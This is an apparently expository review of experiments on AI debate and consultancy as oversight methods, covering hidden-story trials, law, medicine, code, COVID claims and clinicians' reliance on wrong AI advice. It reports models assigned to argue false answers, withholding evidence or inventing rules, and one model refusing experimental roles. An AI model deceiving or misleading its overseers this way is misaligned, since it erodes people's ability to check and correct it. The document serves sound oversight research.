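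Michael and colleagues took this as a hopeful sign for debate. They reasoned that a more skilful honest adviser should overlook less evidence, whereas a more skilful dishonest consultant should hide more. The first claim is less secure than the second, because a dishonest debater would also become more skilful, and the researchers acknowledged that only further experiments could show which side gains more. They also did not find obfuscated arguments to be a significant problem, in contrast to the physics debates. But these advisers could usually point to a passage in the story, which an adviser facing a long chain of physical reasoning could not do.

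### A hidden story with model advisers

Khan and colleagues used GPT-4-Turbo, a later version of GPT-4, as the adviser in their main test with human judges. To make it more persuasive, they had it write sixteen versions of each argument and used another copy of the model to pick the one most likely to convince a judge. The advisers could write at most 900 words in total over the three rounds.

The team recruited 30 judges through an annotation company and kept 21 after a training and testing phase. They selected judges by how often they agreed with one another and how well they explained their decisions. They did not use the answer key, because choosing the highest-scoring judges would have biased the experiment toward the result the team hoped for. The judges then worked through five weeks of trial experiments before the final test, so they were laypeople with respect to the stories but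 had considerable practice in judging arguments.

The final test had 47 questions and produced 953 judgements. Judges were right in 88% of debates and 78% of consultancies. In a separate experiment with 24 questions, judges who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The wording of the answers, or familiarity with how such stories tend to go, may sometimes have revealed which one was right. The benefit of a debate over having no adviser is therefore closer to 28 percentage points than to the 38 suggested by a comparison with guessing, although the two sets of questions may have differed in difficulty.

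#### Asking questions made no difference

Each protocol had an interactive version and a static one, in which the judge read a finished transcript. In static consultancies, another copy of GPT-4-Turbo had asked the questions. Debate was significantly better than consultancy in both versions (p = 0.001 for static and p = 0.048 for interactive). But judges of interactive debates were no more accurate than judges of static ones.

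This surprised the researchers, who had expected judges to steer the advisers towards points the judges were unsure about. It also differs from Irving and Askell's informal trial, in which a silent judge had misunderstood the question. Perhaps an opponent who raises the obvious objections leaves the judge with little to ask. Consistent with this, only 5% of wrong judgements in debates involved a correct adviser who failed to deal with a judge's concern.

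#### When the consultant was wrong

As in the earlier experiment with human advisers, judges did worse when the consultant defended the wrong answer. Since their average accuracy was 78%, they must have rejected less than 78% of the false answers. They must also have rejected at least 56%, the share that would produce this average if they were right every time the consultant was right.

Judges also differed from one another far more with a wrong consultant than with a correct one or in debates. Whether a single wrong consultant misleads a judge seems to depend a lot on the judge, and debate reduces that dependence. If subject knowledge helps judges at all, its effect may be easiest to see with a wrong consultant, because the judge has to come up with the objections. These judges had no such knowledge, so the experiment could not test this.

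Khan and colleagues examined all 161 wrong judgements. Some causes appear in the table, and one judgement can count under several of them.

| Cause of the wrong judgement | Consultancies | Debates |
|---|---|---|
| Judge could not get key evidence from the wrong consultant | 74% | Does not apply |
| Judge trusted the wrong consultant without plausible evidence | 14% | Does not apply |
| Correct adviser chose poor quotations | 13% | 67% |
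| Correct adviser did not answer the opponent properly | Does not apply | 26% |
| Correct answer was difficult to show with quotations | 5% | 26% |
| Judge misread the exchange or missed key evidence | 11% | 25% |

When judges accepted a consultant's wrong answer, they had usually asked for contrary evidence and the consultant had withheld it, as in the lighthouse example, so gullibility alone seldom explained the mistake. In debates, the weak point was usually the model arguing for the correct answer, which failed to use the best quotation in the story or repeated an earlier one.

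Judges could also tell to some extent when they were likely to be wrong. In static debates, 65% of judgements were made with at least 75% confidence, and 94% of those were right. Combining several judges' votes on the same question, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy in debates to between 95% and 98%. This may be because individual judges' mistakes cancelled out or because good arguments in one debate made up for poor ones in another, but the researchers did not settle the question.

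The 88% depends on the adviser as well as the judge. When the same team used two less persuasive models, Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5, consultants arguing for the wrong answer misled people less often, but judges were also less accurate in debates. The experiment used models available around the beginning of 2024 and did not establish whether the trend continues with far more capable advisers.

### Why the results differ

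Michael and colleagues offered three reasons why they had found a benefit when the two earlier studies had not. Their debates had no fixed length, so an adviser who lied always risked another reply. Their judges could ask questions, and they had to rely on the advisers because they could not see the story.

Khan's experiment makes the first two reasons less convincing, because its debates always stopped after three rounds and judges who could not ask questions did as well as those who could. Hiding the story from judges is the most plausible reason of the three. Judges who can search the text may already be right about 80% of the time, as in the two-turn experiment, which leaves little room for arguments to help. They can also check some false claims on their own. In the alien ship example, searching for "bounty" would show whether the story mentions bounty hunters. A judge without the text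 has to notice that the adviser who talks about bounty hunters never quotes a line mentioning them, and an opponent can point this out.

Still, the experiments differ in too many ways to isolate one cause. Judges in the earlier experiments read at most one argument and one rebuttal per side, while those in the later ones usually saw more. The later experimenters also filtered their questions more strictly, which probably removed many of the interpretive questions that worried Parrish's group. None of the four experiments showed the same debates both to judges who had access to the story and to judges who didn't.

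The studies also used different baselines for debate. The two by Parrish's group compared quotations and arguments with quotations alone, while the later studies compared two advisers with one adviser who is wrong half the time. Both sets of results could be right, because arguments may add little to well-chosen quotations, but a second adviser may still help by bringing out quotations that a dishonest consultant would have withheld.

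Some of Khan's findings support the same conclusion. In a survey partway through the trials, 81% of the 16 judges who responded said they relied mostly on quotations. A language model judge was also more accurate when the researchers removed the arguments and left only the quotations. Neither hidden-story experiment tested people with quotations alone, so it is unknown how close they would have come to the 84% or 88% accuracy without the arguments.

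### Lacking the text and lacking the training

The judges in the hidden-story experiments lacked the text but already had the skills to understand it. In Michael's experiment, debates between people revealed only 3.5% of the story on average. The advisers helped by finding the few lines that mattered and showing them to the judge. A lay judge of a chemistry question would also have to work out what the evidence meant, a difficulty no one in these experiments faced.

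Khan and colleagues pointed out that, without verified quotations, an adviser could invent a different story in which the wrong answer was true. They expected debates in other fields to need their own kinds of evidence, such as simulations in mathematics or experimental results in physics. They also warned that a model may know things from its training that it can't easily trace to a source. Michael and colleagues had a similar concern about expert intuition, which may be hard to put into claims that a judge can check.

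This problem seems to arise even in debates about fiction. In a quarter of the failed debates in Khan's test, the correct answer was hard to demonstrate with quotations. Accurate quotations may be even less decisive in a scientific dispute, such as the earlier solvent example.

The judges also had few prior opinions about the questions. Michael and colleagues listed strong prior views and confirmation bias among the things they had not tested. A chemist judging a chemistry question will often favour one answer before hearing either adviser. That preference could protect them from a false argument or make them slow to accept a true one.

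## Lay judges on law, medicine, code and public health

Three teams have measured how accurately people judge questions on law, medicine, code and public health, where understanding the evidence can be harder than finding it. Debate helped less than it had in experiments with stories hidden from the judge, and one team's advisers argued so badly for wrong answers that the experiment could not test debate. Advisers were wrong more often in some projects than in others, so the consultancy figures are not directly comparable.

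### Questioning a model that is usually right

Recchia and colleagues recruited 192 people online for their first study. Each person answered four two-option questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language with a strict logical grammar. The adviser was GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model. The researchers had already asked it every question, and they chose each person's set so that it had answered exactly three of the four correctly. They did not assign it a side, so this was an open consultancy. A participant who copied its earlier answers would have scored 75%.

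Participants first answered alone and gave a probability. They then questioned the model freely and answered again, spending about seven minutes on a typical question. The instructions included tactics that seemed to have helped in Bowman's trial, such as asking for particular facts before an answer, or testing each option as a separate true-or-false question. Participants had no other source to consult.

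They were right 55% of the time alone and 71% of the time after talking to the model. The model itself was right 75% of the time, and chance is unlikely to explain the 4-point gap (p = 0.007). A judge who knew 10% of the answers and guessed the rest would also score 55% alone. If that judge accepted the model's answer whenever they didn't know, they would score about 77.5%, assuming their knowledge was unrelated to the model's errors. People seem to have done worse by questioning the model than they would have by simply deferring to it.

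According to the paper's counts, the model's earlier answer was wrong in 192 of the 768 judgements, and participants ended up right in 72 of those, a wrong-side rejection rate of 37.5%. Overall accuracy was 71%, so participants must have been right in about 82% of the 576 cases where the model had been right. This means they rejected roughly 100 correct answers, compared with 72 wrong ones.

Recchia and colleagues read those 72 conversations and found that questioning had succeeded in only 40 of them, or about a fifth of the 192 cases. In those 40, participants had caught the model contradicting itself, worked out the answer by probing it in different ways, or both. In 20 others, the model had argued for the correct answer this time, despite getting it wrong earlier. In four more, the participant had apparently entered the opposite of what they meant. One person had broken the rules by asking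 an outside source, one already knew the answer, and six had learned nothing useful. Successful questioning also depended heavily on contradictions, which a model with consistent but mistaken information might not produce.

Michael's judges rejected 60% of the false arguments they heard from human consultants, compared with 37.5% in Recchia's study. This difference doesn't show that lay people are worse at spotting false arguments about law than about fiction. Michael's judges knew that a coin toss had chosen the consultant's side, whereas Recchia's participants knew that their adviser was usually right, so it was reasonable for them to demand more evidence before rejecting an answer.

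#### Reading both sides first

Before the conversation, half of the participants read two short arguments written by the model, one for each answer. This resembles the single-turn debates that Parrish's group had tested on stories, except that the judge could then question the model. Accuracy was 73% with the arguments and 69% without them. In Recchia and colleagues' preregistered tests, the arguments gave no significant overall benefit.

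On questions the model had got wrong, they did find that participants who had seen both arguments were more accurate than those who hadn't (p < 0.001). But the researchers had not planned this comparison, and anyone who checks enough subgroups will eventually find a striking difference by chance. They had planned a related test of whether the arguments made people more selective about when to move towards the model's answer, and found no such effect (p = 0.48).

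Reading the arguments for both sides clearly made participants trust the model less. Talking to the model multiplied the odds that participants gave its answer by about 5 if they had not read both sides, and by about 2.9 if they had. General distrust like this should help when the model is wrong and hurt when it is right. Encouragingly, Recchia and colleagues saw no loss of accuracy on the questions the model got right. But participants who had read both sides gave final probabilities that were further from the truth on average, because the others trusted the model more firmly and it was usually correct.

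Reasoning ability explained little of the variation in accuracy between people. Numeracy test scores correlated only weakly with accuracy (r = 0.25), and the correlation disappeared in the fuller statistical models. The researchers also promised half of the participants £6 if imitating their questioning made GPT-3.5 at least ten points more accurate on 72 similar questions. The promise made no detectable difference, and nobody earned the money, though one participant with unusually long conversations came within a fraction of a point.

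### Twenty minutes of research

In their main study, Recchia and colleagues gave participants more than seven minutes and let them check the model's answers against other sources online. They hired 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom to work through 48 questions over several weeks, again on the two branches of law, Lojban and medicine (this time only surgery). For each question, participants gave a starting probability, read a written answer by GPT-4 and gave a second probability. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without AI tools, and gave a final probability. GPT-4 was wrong on 12 of the 48 questions. Participants could not question it, so this was an open consultancy with a fixed text and a search engine.

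Roughly half of the participants also received six suggestions from GPT-4 about what to look up to check its answer. One question asks which of two Lojban sentences better translates "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." GPT-4 explains that the sentences differ in one word, which means "cry" in one and "scream" in the other. The first two suggestions are to look up those two words, and a dictionary should largely settle the question. Questions on evidence law are harder to check this way, because someone can find the right rule and still misjudge whether an exception applies.

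Participants who saw only the answer were right on 74% of questions, and those who also had the suggestions were right on 73% (p = 0.19). Both figures are again close to the 75% they would have scored by always copying the adviser.

#### Confidence in wrong answers

Among participants without the suggestions, the odds they assigned to the correct answer rose by a factor of 3.2 between the first estimate and the last. The research they did after reading GPT-4's answer accounted for a factor of about 2.2. These increases may not reflect successful checking, because GPT-4 was right on three-quarters of the questions, and a person who grew more confident in everything it wrote would also show a rise.

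On the twelve questions that GPT-4 got wrong, which are the real test, people became more confident in the wrong answer after researching the question, whether or not they had the suggestions. The research still had some value, because the odds participants gave GPT-4's answer grew by a factor about half as large when the answer was wrong as when it was right.

Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour whatever supports an existing belief. Participants' own explanations fit this. One concluded that a piece of hearsay was admissible because several exceptions seemed to cover it, and saw no reason to choose the other option. Another was nearly certain of GPT-4's answer because they had found nothing that specifically disputed it. A third had not really understood the legal question and wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer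 AI provided".

The third participant's reasoning is not obviously biased. If an adviser is right 75% of the time and the research is inconclusive, 75% is about the right level of confidence. The mistake is becoming more confident because a search turned up no objection. Someone who doesn't know what an objection would look like is unlikely to find one, so an empty search should hardly change their confidence.

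#### What the adviser added

Another ten people answered the same questions with web search but without an AI answer, and averaged 73%. The group was small and the researchers had not assigned people to it at random, but the result suggests that GPT-4's answers added little to what people could find for themselves.

Seeing GPT-4's answers may have made participants' accuracy more similar. The standard deviation was 12 percentage points in the group without advice and 4 among those who saw only GPT-4's answer. Two of the ten people without advice scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 participants in the main study, while two others scored 50% and 58%, lower than almost all of them. This is roughly what one would expect if most advised participants mostly followed GPT-4, because anyone who always did so would score 75%. Advice of this quality helps poor researchers but may lower the scores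 of very good ones.

It is not clear what the two best researchers did differently. Recchia and colleagues trained a newer model, GPT-4o, on 72 records of their searches, hoping it would learn the method. The trained model did no better than GPT-4o answering the questions directly.

#### Did experience in the subject help?

Most participants were lay judges, but some reported experience in medicine, law or invented languages. None of these kinds of experience had a significant effect on the probability they gave the correct answer. Few analyses in this research consider participants' backgrounds, and it would be easy to read too much into this result.

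The statistical model estimated a single effect for each kind of experience across all 48 questions. The estimate for legal experience therefore measured whether people who had it did better overall, including on surgery and Lojban, and this average could easily have hidden a lawyer's advantage on contract law. The survey also recorded experience as a yes-or-no answer, which is far from establishing that someone is a domain expert. The result gives little reason to think that subject knowledge is useless to a judge.

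For each of the twelve questions that GPT-4 got wrong, the researchers also asked a domain expert which of its six suggestions would probably lead a non-expert towards the correct answer. The experts picked at least one suggestion from every list, but on average only 39% of the suggestions, and 55% of those that GPT-4 had marked as high priority. Lay judges had to choose among the six suggestions without knowing which would help. In the first wave of the study, people with the suggestions did slightly worse than people without them (72% against 74%, p = 0.027). The difference disappeared in a second, smaller wave, in which participants earned a $15 bonus for each correct answer.

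The ability to recognize which fact would decide a question may be one of the main things a judge gains from training. Recchia and colleagues note that the bias they found might not carry over to settings where evaluation is easier, such as those with expert judges, but they did not test this. They also knew of no public experiment in which any oversight method had beaten open consultancy with human judges and a leading model as the adviser.

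### Judges who could not program

Nobody had told GPT-4 to defend its mistakes in that study, but a group at New York University that included Michael and Mahdi wanted advisers who would deliberately defend a wrong answer to people with no knowledge of the subject. *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes two pilots in which non-programmers judged questions about computer code. The judge saw a short function, an input and two possible outputs, with nothing hidden, and had to say which output the function would return. The group hoped that if non-programmers could judge such questions well, human experts might be able to supervise systems that understand things no human does.

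The five judges had already taken part in Khan's experiments. Copies of a language model served as advisers in debates and 50/50 consultancies, and judges could ask questions and search the web. The first pilot used GPT-4-Turbo and fairly easy functions. The second used Claude 3 Opus, a 2024 model, and functions as difficult as those in programming interviews.

| | First pilot | Second pilot |
|---|---|---|
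| Correct judgements in debate | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Correct judgements in consultancy | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Average confidence in the correct answer, consultant correct | 84% | 66% |
| Average confidence in the correct answer, consultant wrong | 80% | 88% |

Consultancy did better than debate in both pilots, but the results are too weak to show a real difference. Even with the pilots combined, chance alone would produce a gap this large about a third of the time (p ≈ 0.34), and each pilot used only four different questions.

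The averages also show how few false arguments the judges faced. In the first pilot, the reported means were 84% with correct consultants, 80% with wrong ones and 82% overall, which is possible only if there were five of each. In the second, the overall mean of 70% requires eight correct consultants and two wrong ones. Judges in that pilot therefore reached 90% accuracy with consultants that happened to be right 80% of the time. Across both pilots, judges met a wrong consultant seven times and rejected its answer every time.

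#### Why the project stopped

Consultants arguing for wrong answers never fooled the judges, which was bad news for the researchers. They had included consultancy partly to check the experiment itself. If a consultant really understands something the judge doesn't, a dishonest consultant should often be able to fool the judge. Since this never happened, the set-up did not contain the problem that debate is supposed to solve.

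The arguments for wrong answers were often so absurd that a judge could reject them without knowing anything about programming. One function counted the sentences that begin with "I", and its input was "Hello world". The consultant assigned to defend the wrong output, 1, claimed that the phrase met the condition through an abstract, metaphorical logic. In a debate, an adviser conceded that its own answer was implausible. In the second pilot, a consultant stated that 14 is less than 5.

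Some judges didn't need the arguments. One wrote that they had worked through the computation step by step and arrived at one of the two answers. The researchers did not measure these judges' accuracy without an adviser, so the 80% to 100% accuracy could partly reflect what a patient person can work out alone.

Both wrong judgements in the first pilot's debates concerned the same function, which takes the numbers 8 and 3. The two answer options were 22 and 222. The code closely resembles the standard routine for writing 8 in base 3, which gives 22, but the code shown in the write-up subtracts where the standard routine divides, so following it line by line gives 222. A programmer who recognized the routine and stopped reading might have chosen 22, while a novice who traced each step would have reached 222.

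The team tried to make the wrong side more convincing. They moved to harder functions because judges found the first set too easy, but then the advisers defending correct answers also began making mistakes. Claude 3 Opus refused to take part if its instructions hinted at misleading anyone, and on easy questions it sometimes switched to the correct answer partway through. The researchers removed those hints and instead gave the wrong side a falsified record of how the function's variables changed as it ran, but this helped only slightly.

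Judges rarely used the web search either, averaging 0.8 to 2.3 searches per session, depending on the pilot and the protocol. Some searched for the name of a variable, not realizing that programmers choose such names freely and that they have no meaning outside the program. This worried the team because a clever adviser could invent rules for the programming language and apply them consistently. Verified quotations prevent the equivalent trick with stories. A non-programmer could have looked up the real rules, but would have needed to know what to look for, as with the research suggestions on surgery and law.

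The team ended the project in this form but did not regard it as evidence against debate. They thought the work would need models trained to argue persuasively for false answers. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) later returned to questions about code in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, using language models as judges instead of humans. They found that debate beat consultancy once the judge was capable enough.

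### A wrong belief or no belief

Few people without programming experience have a prior opinion about what a function returns, but many have one about whether masks work. Lay judges can get the same score whether they lack opinions or hold some mistaken ones. Someone who knows a quarter of the answers and guesses the rest will be right about 63% of the time, and so will someone who holds a firm opinion on every question and is wrong on about 37% of them. The first person needs information, while the second has to give up a belief and may use any weak argument for it as an excuse to keep it.

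Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, selected judges with strong opinions about COVID-19 from 650 candidates. Of these judges, 34 held mainstream views on matters such as vaccines and masks, and 34 held sceptical views. The judges assessed 121 claims that earlier researchers had checked against scientific articles. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block viral aerosols less well than surgical masks. GPT-4o was the adviser in both protocols and had reference sources to cite, and judges could ask questions over three rounds. The consultancy used the standard 50/50 design.

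Judges also recorded an answer before hearing any arguments, so each group provides its own baseline.

| Judges | Protocol | Sessions | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | Debate | 232 | 64.2% | 71.1% |
| Mainstream | Consultancy | 227 | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | Debate | 216 | 62.0% | 69.0% |
| Sceptical | Consultancy | 221 | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Across both groups, judges were right in 70% of debates and 60% of consultancies. Debate raised accuracy by about seven points over the judges' own first answers, a modest gain compared with Khan's experiment, where judges of debates were about 28 points more accurate than judges with no adviser. The comparison is loose because the models, questions and judges were all different. Khan's judges also had almost no information to start with, while the initial opinions of these judges were right more often than not.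 Debate's advantage over consultancy was 15 points for mainstream judges and about 5 for sceptical ones, though the second difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.2).

A later version of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* adds human judges for climate claims, which only language models judged in the earlier version. Debate outperformed consultancy by 4 to 10% across the two topics.

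In their first answers, sceptical judges were only two to four points less accurate than mainstream ones. A person's general outlook on the pandemic is evidently a poor guide to whether they are right on a specific claim. For example, someone who rightly believes that masks work may wrongly reject the claim about cloth ones. The labels "mainstream" and "sceptical" therefore do not separate people with true beliefs from people with false ones, and the judge's first answer to the claim is a better guide.

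#### When the consultant contradicts the judge

Rahman and colleagues divided the consultancies by whether the judge started with the right answer and whether the consultant defended it. The last three columns show the share of judges who were right at the end.

| Judge's first answer | Consultant's answer | Sessions | All judges | Mainstream | Sceptical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 135 | 89.6% | 91.2% | 88.1% |
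| Right | Wrong | 140 | 49.3% | 39.5% | 60.9% |
| Wrong | Right | 83 | 74.7% | 77.5% | 72.1% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 90 | 18.9% | 9.3% | 27.7% |

Judges rejected the consultant's argument in 37% of the sessions in which it argued for the wrong side. The rate was 29% for mainstream judges and 47% for sceptical ones. Sceptical judges were also a little less likely to accept a correct argument, so they may simply have trusted the AI adviser less. That helps when the adviser is wrong half the time, but would make them less accurate with a more reliable one. Because each person judged several claims, the gap is less certain than the number of sessions suggests. In a model that allowed for this, the two groups' overall accuracy in consultancy did not differ significantly (p = 0.11).

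By Rahman and colleagues' counts, judges changed their first answer in about 60% of the sessions in which the consultant contradicted it. This is evidence against their claim that disagreement with a consultant often triggers resistance. In 140 sessions, the judge was right at first and then heard a false argument. Judges gave up the correct answer in about half of these, so being right without much understanding of the evidence gave them little protection.

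#### What debate changed

Mainstream judges did better in debates than in consultancies almost entirely because they abandoned fewer of their correct first answers, 13% compared with 36%. They corrected their wrong first answers about equally often, 43% of the time in debates and 42% in consultancies. A second adviser seems to have given judges a reason to keep a correct answer that a single dishonest adviser would have talked them out of.

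Debate corrected firm mistakes less often than tentative ones. Among judges who started out wrong with low confidence, 62% ended up right after a debate and 54% after a consultancy. Among those who started out wrong with high confidence, 33% ended up right after a debate and 42% after a consultancy. Neither difference between the protocols is statistically significant, but the correction rate after debates fell by almost half as initial confidence rose. A judge who lacks an answer can take one from whichever adviser argues better, whereas a judge who is sure of a wrong answer hears an adviser defend it in every debate but in only about half of consultancies.

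Lack of knowledge and a wrong prior belief are different problems for a judge, but the first can turn into the second as soon as an adviser speaks. Most of Recchia's freelancers had no view on a point of surgery or evidence law when they first read the question. A minute later they had GPT-4's view, and on twelve questions they then researched a false belief as if it were their own.

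## Judges who know more compared with judges who know less

Comparing the accuracy of chemists and non-chemists who judge the same chemistry debates would directly test whether subject knowledge helps a judge. No published experiment appears to have made this kind of comparison, with GPQA or any other set of specialist questions. The available evidence is less direct, and much of it comes from people who received a single piece of wrong advice and heard no debate.

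Even the newest debates on specialist subjects use only lay judges. For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 questions about ten scientific and technological developments that few people know much about, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). The advisers were copies of Claude Opus 4.5, a 2025 model. Judges answered before and after the exchange. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate (p = 0.028) and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% with consultancy, but the debate group started ten points lower, so it had more room to improve. The percentages are consistent with 92 debate judges and 80 consultancy judges, and with groups of that size the two final scores do not differ significantly (p ≈ 0.24). A specialist could easily score higher than 58% on these questions.

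Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, came closer to a comparison because they asked judges about their experience. Each of 369 people read one debate between language models about a detective story, without seeing the story itself, and chose between the true culprit and an innocent suspect. The study was mainly about rhetoric. In most debates the researchers had one side use jargon, logical fallacies, extra length or repeated appeals to its opening facts, which moved judgements towards that side by 8.6 percentage points.

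Experience did not help. People who had judged or taken part in debates were no more accurate than others, and people who knew the rhetorical trick in question followed it just as often. Judges who were very familiar with detective stories and puzzles were right 42% of the time, compared with 58% for those with little familiarity (p = 0.048). This difference could well be due to chance, since the researchers tested four kinds of experience and several outcomes. The whole group was right only about 52% of the time, and with nearly everyone guessing, the analysis had little skill to detect.

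Reading a lot of detective fiction also doesn't give anyone inside knowledge of a particular theft. These judges were all missing the same text, so the result is better evidence about general skill in weighing arguments than about subject knowledge. Irving and Askell had hoped that this skill would carry over between fields. One finding suggests that better judges might rely more on physical evidence. In the debates about a stolen necklace, 29 of the 34 judges who explained their choice by physical evidence were right, compared with only 4 of the 16 who gave other reasons, several of whom had fixed on a suspect with large pockets. Liu and colleagues did not test whether training would teach people to look at the heel marks instead.

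### Answering from knowledge or from the conversation

The sandwiching trial by Bowman and colleagues allows another kind of comparison, because the participants knew some of the answers and not others. They answered one sample of four-option questions alone and a different sample with a model they could question freely.

| | Exam questions | QuALITY, five-minute limit |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
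| Model, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model, best of 20 worked answers | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Predicted if people answered what they knew and otherwise copied the model | 75.6% | 72.0% |

The last row applies the know-or-defer model to four options. Someone who knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest scores k + (1 − k)/4 alone. On the exam questions, a score of 57.2% means that k is about 43%. If the same person copies the model's direct answer whenever they don't know, they should score

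0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572 = 75.6%

Participants achieved almost exactly this. The match is partly luck, because each condition used only 100 questions and either figure could be off by several points. The estimate also assumes that the model's mistakes were unrelated to which answers people knew. Still, the gain on exam questions is no larger than people could have achieved without evaluating any arguments.

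On QuALITY, participants beat the prediction by almost five points. They reported asking the model for quotations and searching the story for the terms it mentioned. The difference may be due to this checking or to chance.

#### Longer conversations and harder questions

Recchia and colleagues looked for signs of deference in conversation length. On exam questions, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages when they answered correctly and 5.6 when they answered incorrectly. In a replication, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. Participants who reset the conversation, a tactic for catching the model in a contradiction, were also less likely to be right. The researchers took this pattern as a sign of the know-or-defer strategy.

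A simpler explanation is that hard questions could lead to both long conversations and wrong answers, even if every message helped. Recchia reports no adjustment for difficulty.

The QuALITY results are inconclusive. Conversations on that task were equally long whether the answer was right or wrong. Hard questions should have led to longer conversations there too, but the five-minute limit may have cut them short.

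The data could support a better test, since four people answered the same 100 exam questions with the model's help. Researchers could compare short and long conversations about the same question. If difficulty explains the pattern, the people who talked longer should be wrong no more often than the others. If they are still wrong more often, differences in what each person knew become a more likely cause. That result would not show that questioning the model was useless, because people who don't know an answer have the most reason to ask. To test that, the experimenters would have had to record each person's answers before the conversations, as Recchia's team did in its own experiments.

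A strict version of the know-or-defer account doesn't fit the conversations very well either. If people had stopped as soon as they knew the answer and kept talking only when they didn't, nearly all the short conversations would have ended correctly, and the long ones would have been right about 57% of the time. The actual decline was gentler, with each extra message associated with 7% lower odds of a correct answer in the original data and 15% lower odds in the replication. For someone with an 80% chance of being right, five more messages would correspond to a chance of about 74% in the original data or 64% in the replication.

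Participants' notes suggest that they had learned to trust the model on facts and to distrust its arithmetic and long chains of reasoning. This is a modest form of oversight that doesn't require knowing the answer. The interface showed them the correct answer after every question, which gave them a chance to learn where the model went wrong, but their accuracy rose by only 0.7% on average between the first and second halves of the work.

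Bowman's group acknowledged that excluding the two high scorers made it harder to observe cases where the model failed to help. The exclusion also removed the only chance to see how a knowledgeable judge uses a less reliable adviser. By the same arithmetic as before, a person who scores 84% alone on the exam questions would reach about 91% by copying the model on the ones they don't know. A lower score would have meant that the model led them to abandon answers they knew.

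### Radiologists and dermatologists

The best evidence on how trained people respond to wrong advice comes from medicine. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave the same advice to 27 radiologists with different amounts of experience. The radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious they looked. Each image came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

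| Experience | Correct rating when the suggestion was correct | Correct rating when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The second column gives a minimum for how often radiologists rejected wrong suggestions, since a radiologist could reject one and still choose another wrong rating. The most experienced group was right more than twice as often as the least experienced when the suggestion was wrong, and did no worse when it was correct. General distrust of the AI would have lowered their accuracy when the suggestion was correct, so they seem to have been able to tell good suggestions from bad ones. This is the clearest sign in this research that knowing more helps a person reject a false answer.

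The study is also small, and even the very experienced radiologists were wrong in more than half of the misleading cases. The suggestions were ratings without arguments, so a radiologist who ignored one had no reasoning to assess and may simply have seen the right answer in the image. Another review, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, reports the same tendency more broadly, with non-specialists and junior trainees agreeing more often with wrong AI outputs.

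In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone. They then saw a language model's answer with passages from guidelines and a textbook, which made the advice closer to an argument. They said whether each passage supported the model's answer and could change their own. This was an open consultancy with written sources. Nearly half of the judges had at least ten years of experience after residency.

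The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But the counts in the paper imply that the model was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, so physicians who copied its answer every time would have scored 87.5%. Their accuracy rose from 73% to 90% when the model was right and fell from 52% to 34% when it was wrong.

That 34% shows that an adviser whom specialists have reason to trust can lead them to get many questions wrong that they would otherwise get right, even when they are working in their own field with sources in front of them. It is close to the 37.5% that Recchia's lay participants scored when their adviser was wrong, but this doesn't show that physicians judge no better than lay people, because the questions, models and numbers of answer options all differed.

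#### What a citation does

In 48 cases, the physicians first answered correctly and then saw a wrong answer from the model. They kept their own answer in 31 of these (64.6%). They did so in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the cited passages supported the model's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did.

A citation can be genuine and on topic without establishing the answer. A specialist might be expected to notice this more reliably than these physicians did. However, the study did not vary the citations, so a physician who was already wavering may have been readier to see support in a passage, in which case the doubt came before the rating. With only 48 cases, the rate of 64.6% could also plausibly be anything from 51% to 78%.

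Citations also helped correct physicians' mistakes. Physicians who started out wrong switched to the model's correct answer in 77% of cases when they saw a supporting passage and 34% when they didn't. Warning physicians to be more suspicious of citations might therefore prevent some mistakes but leave others uncorrected.

### Resistance and distrust

People who distrust all advice will also reject wrong advice at a high rate, so rejection rates should be read alongside the rate at which people accept correct advice. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) reports both rates for non-experts on an art task and for professionals on a dermatology task. Chanda's study provides a third set of figures, for physicians.

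| Judges | Kept a correct first answer against wrong advice | Switched to correct advice after a wrong first answer |
|---|---|---|
| Non-experts, art | 66.6% | 30.6% |
| Professionals, dermatology | 85.1% | 10.0% |
| Physicians, dermatology questions with citations | 64.6% | 64.3% |

The professionals on the dermatology task gave up a correct answer for a wrong one in about 15% of cases and a wrong answer for a correct one in only 10%. They seem to have been reluctant to change their minds in either direction. The physicians with citations corrected a wrong answer nearly twice as often as they abandoned a right one. The second column therefore favors the physicians, whereas the first column alone puts the professionals well ahead and the physicians no higher than amateurs judging art.

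Even that gap may overstate how well the physicians evaluated the advice. People who start with the right answer often have better reasons for it than people who start with the wrong one, so they will hold on to it more firmly whether or not they examine the advice.

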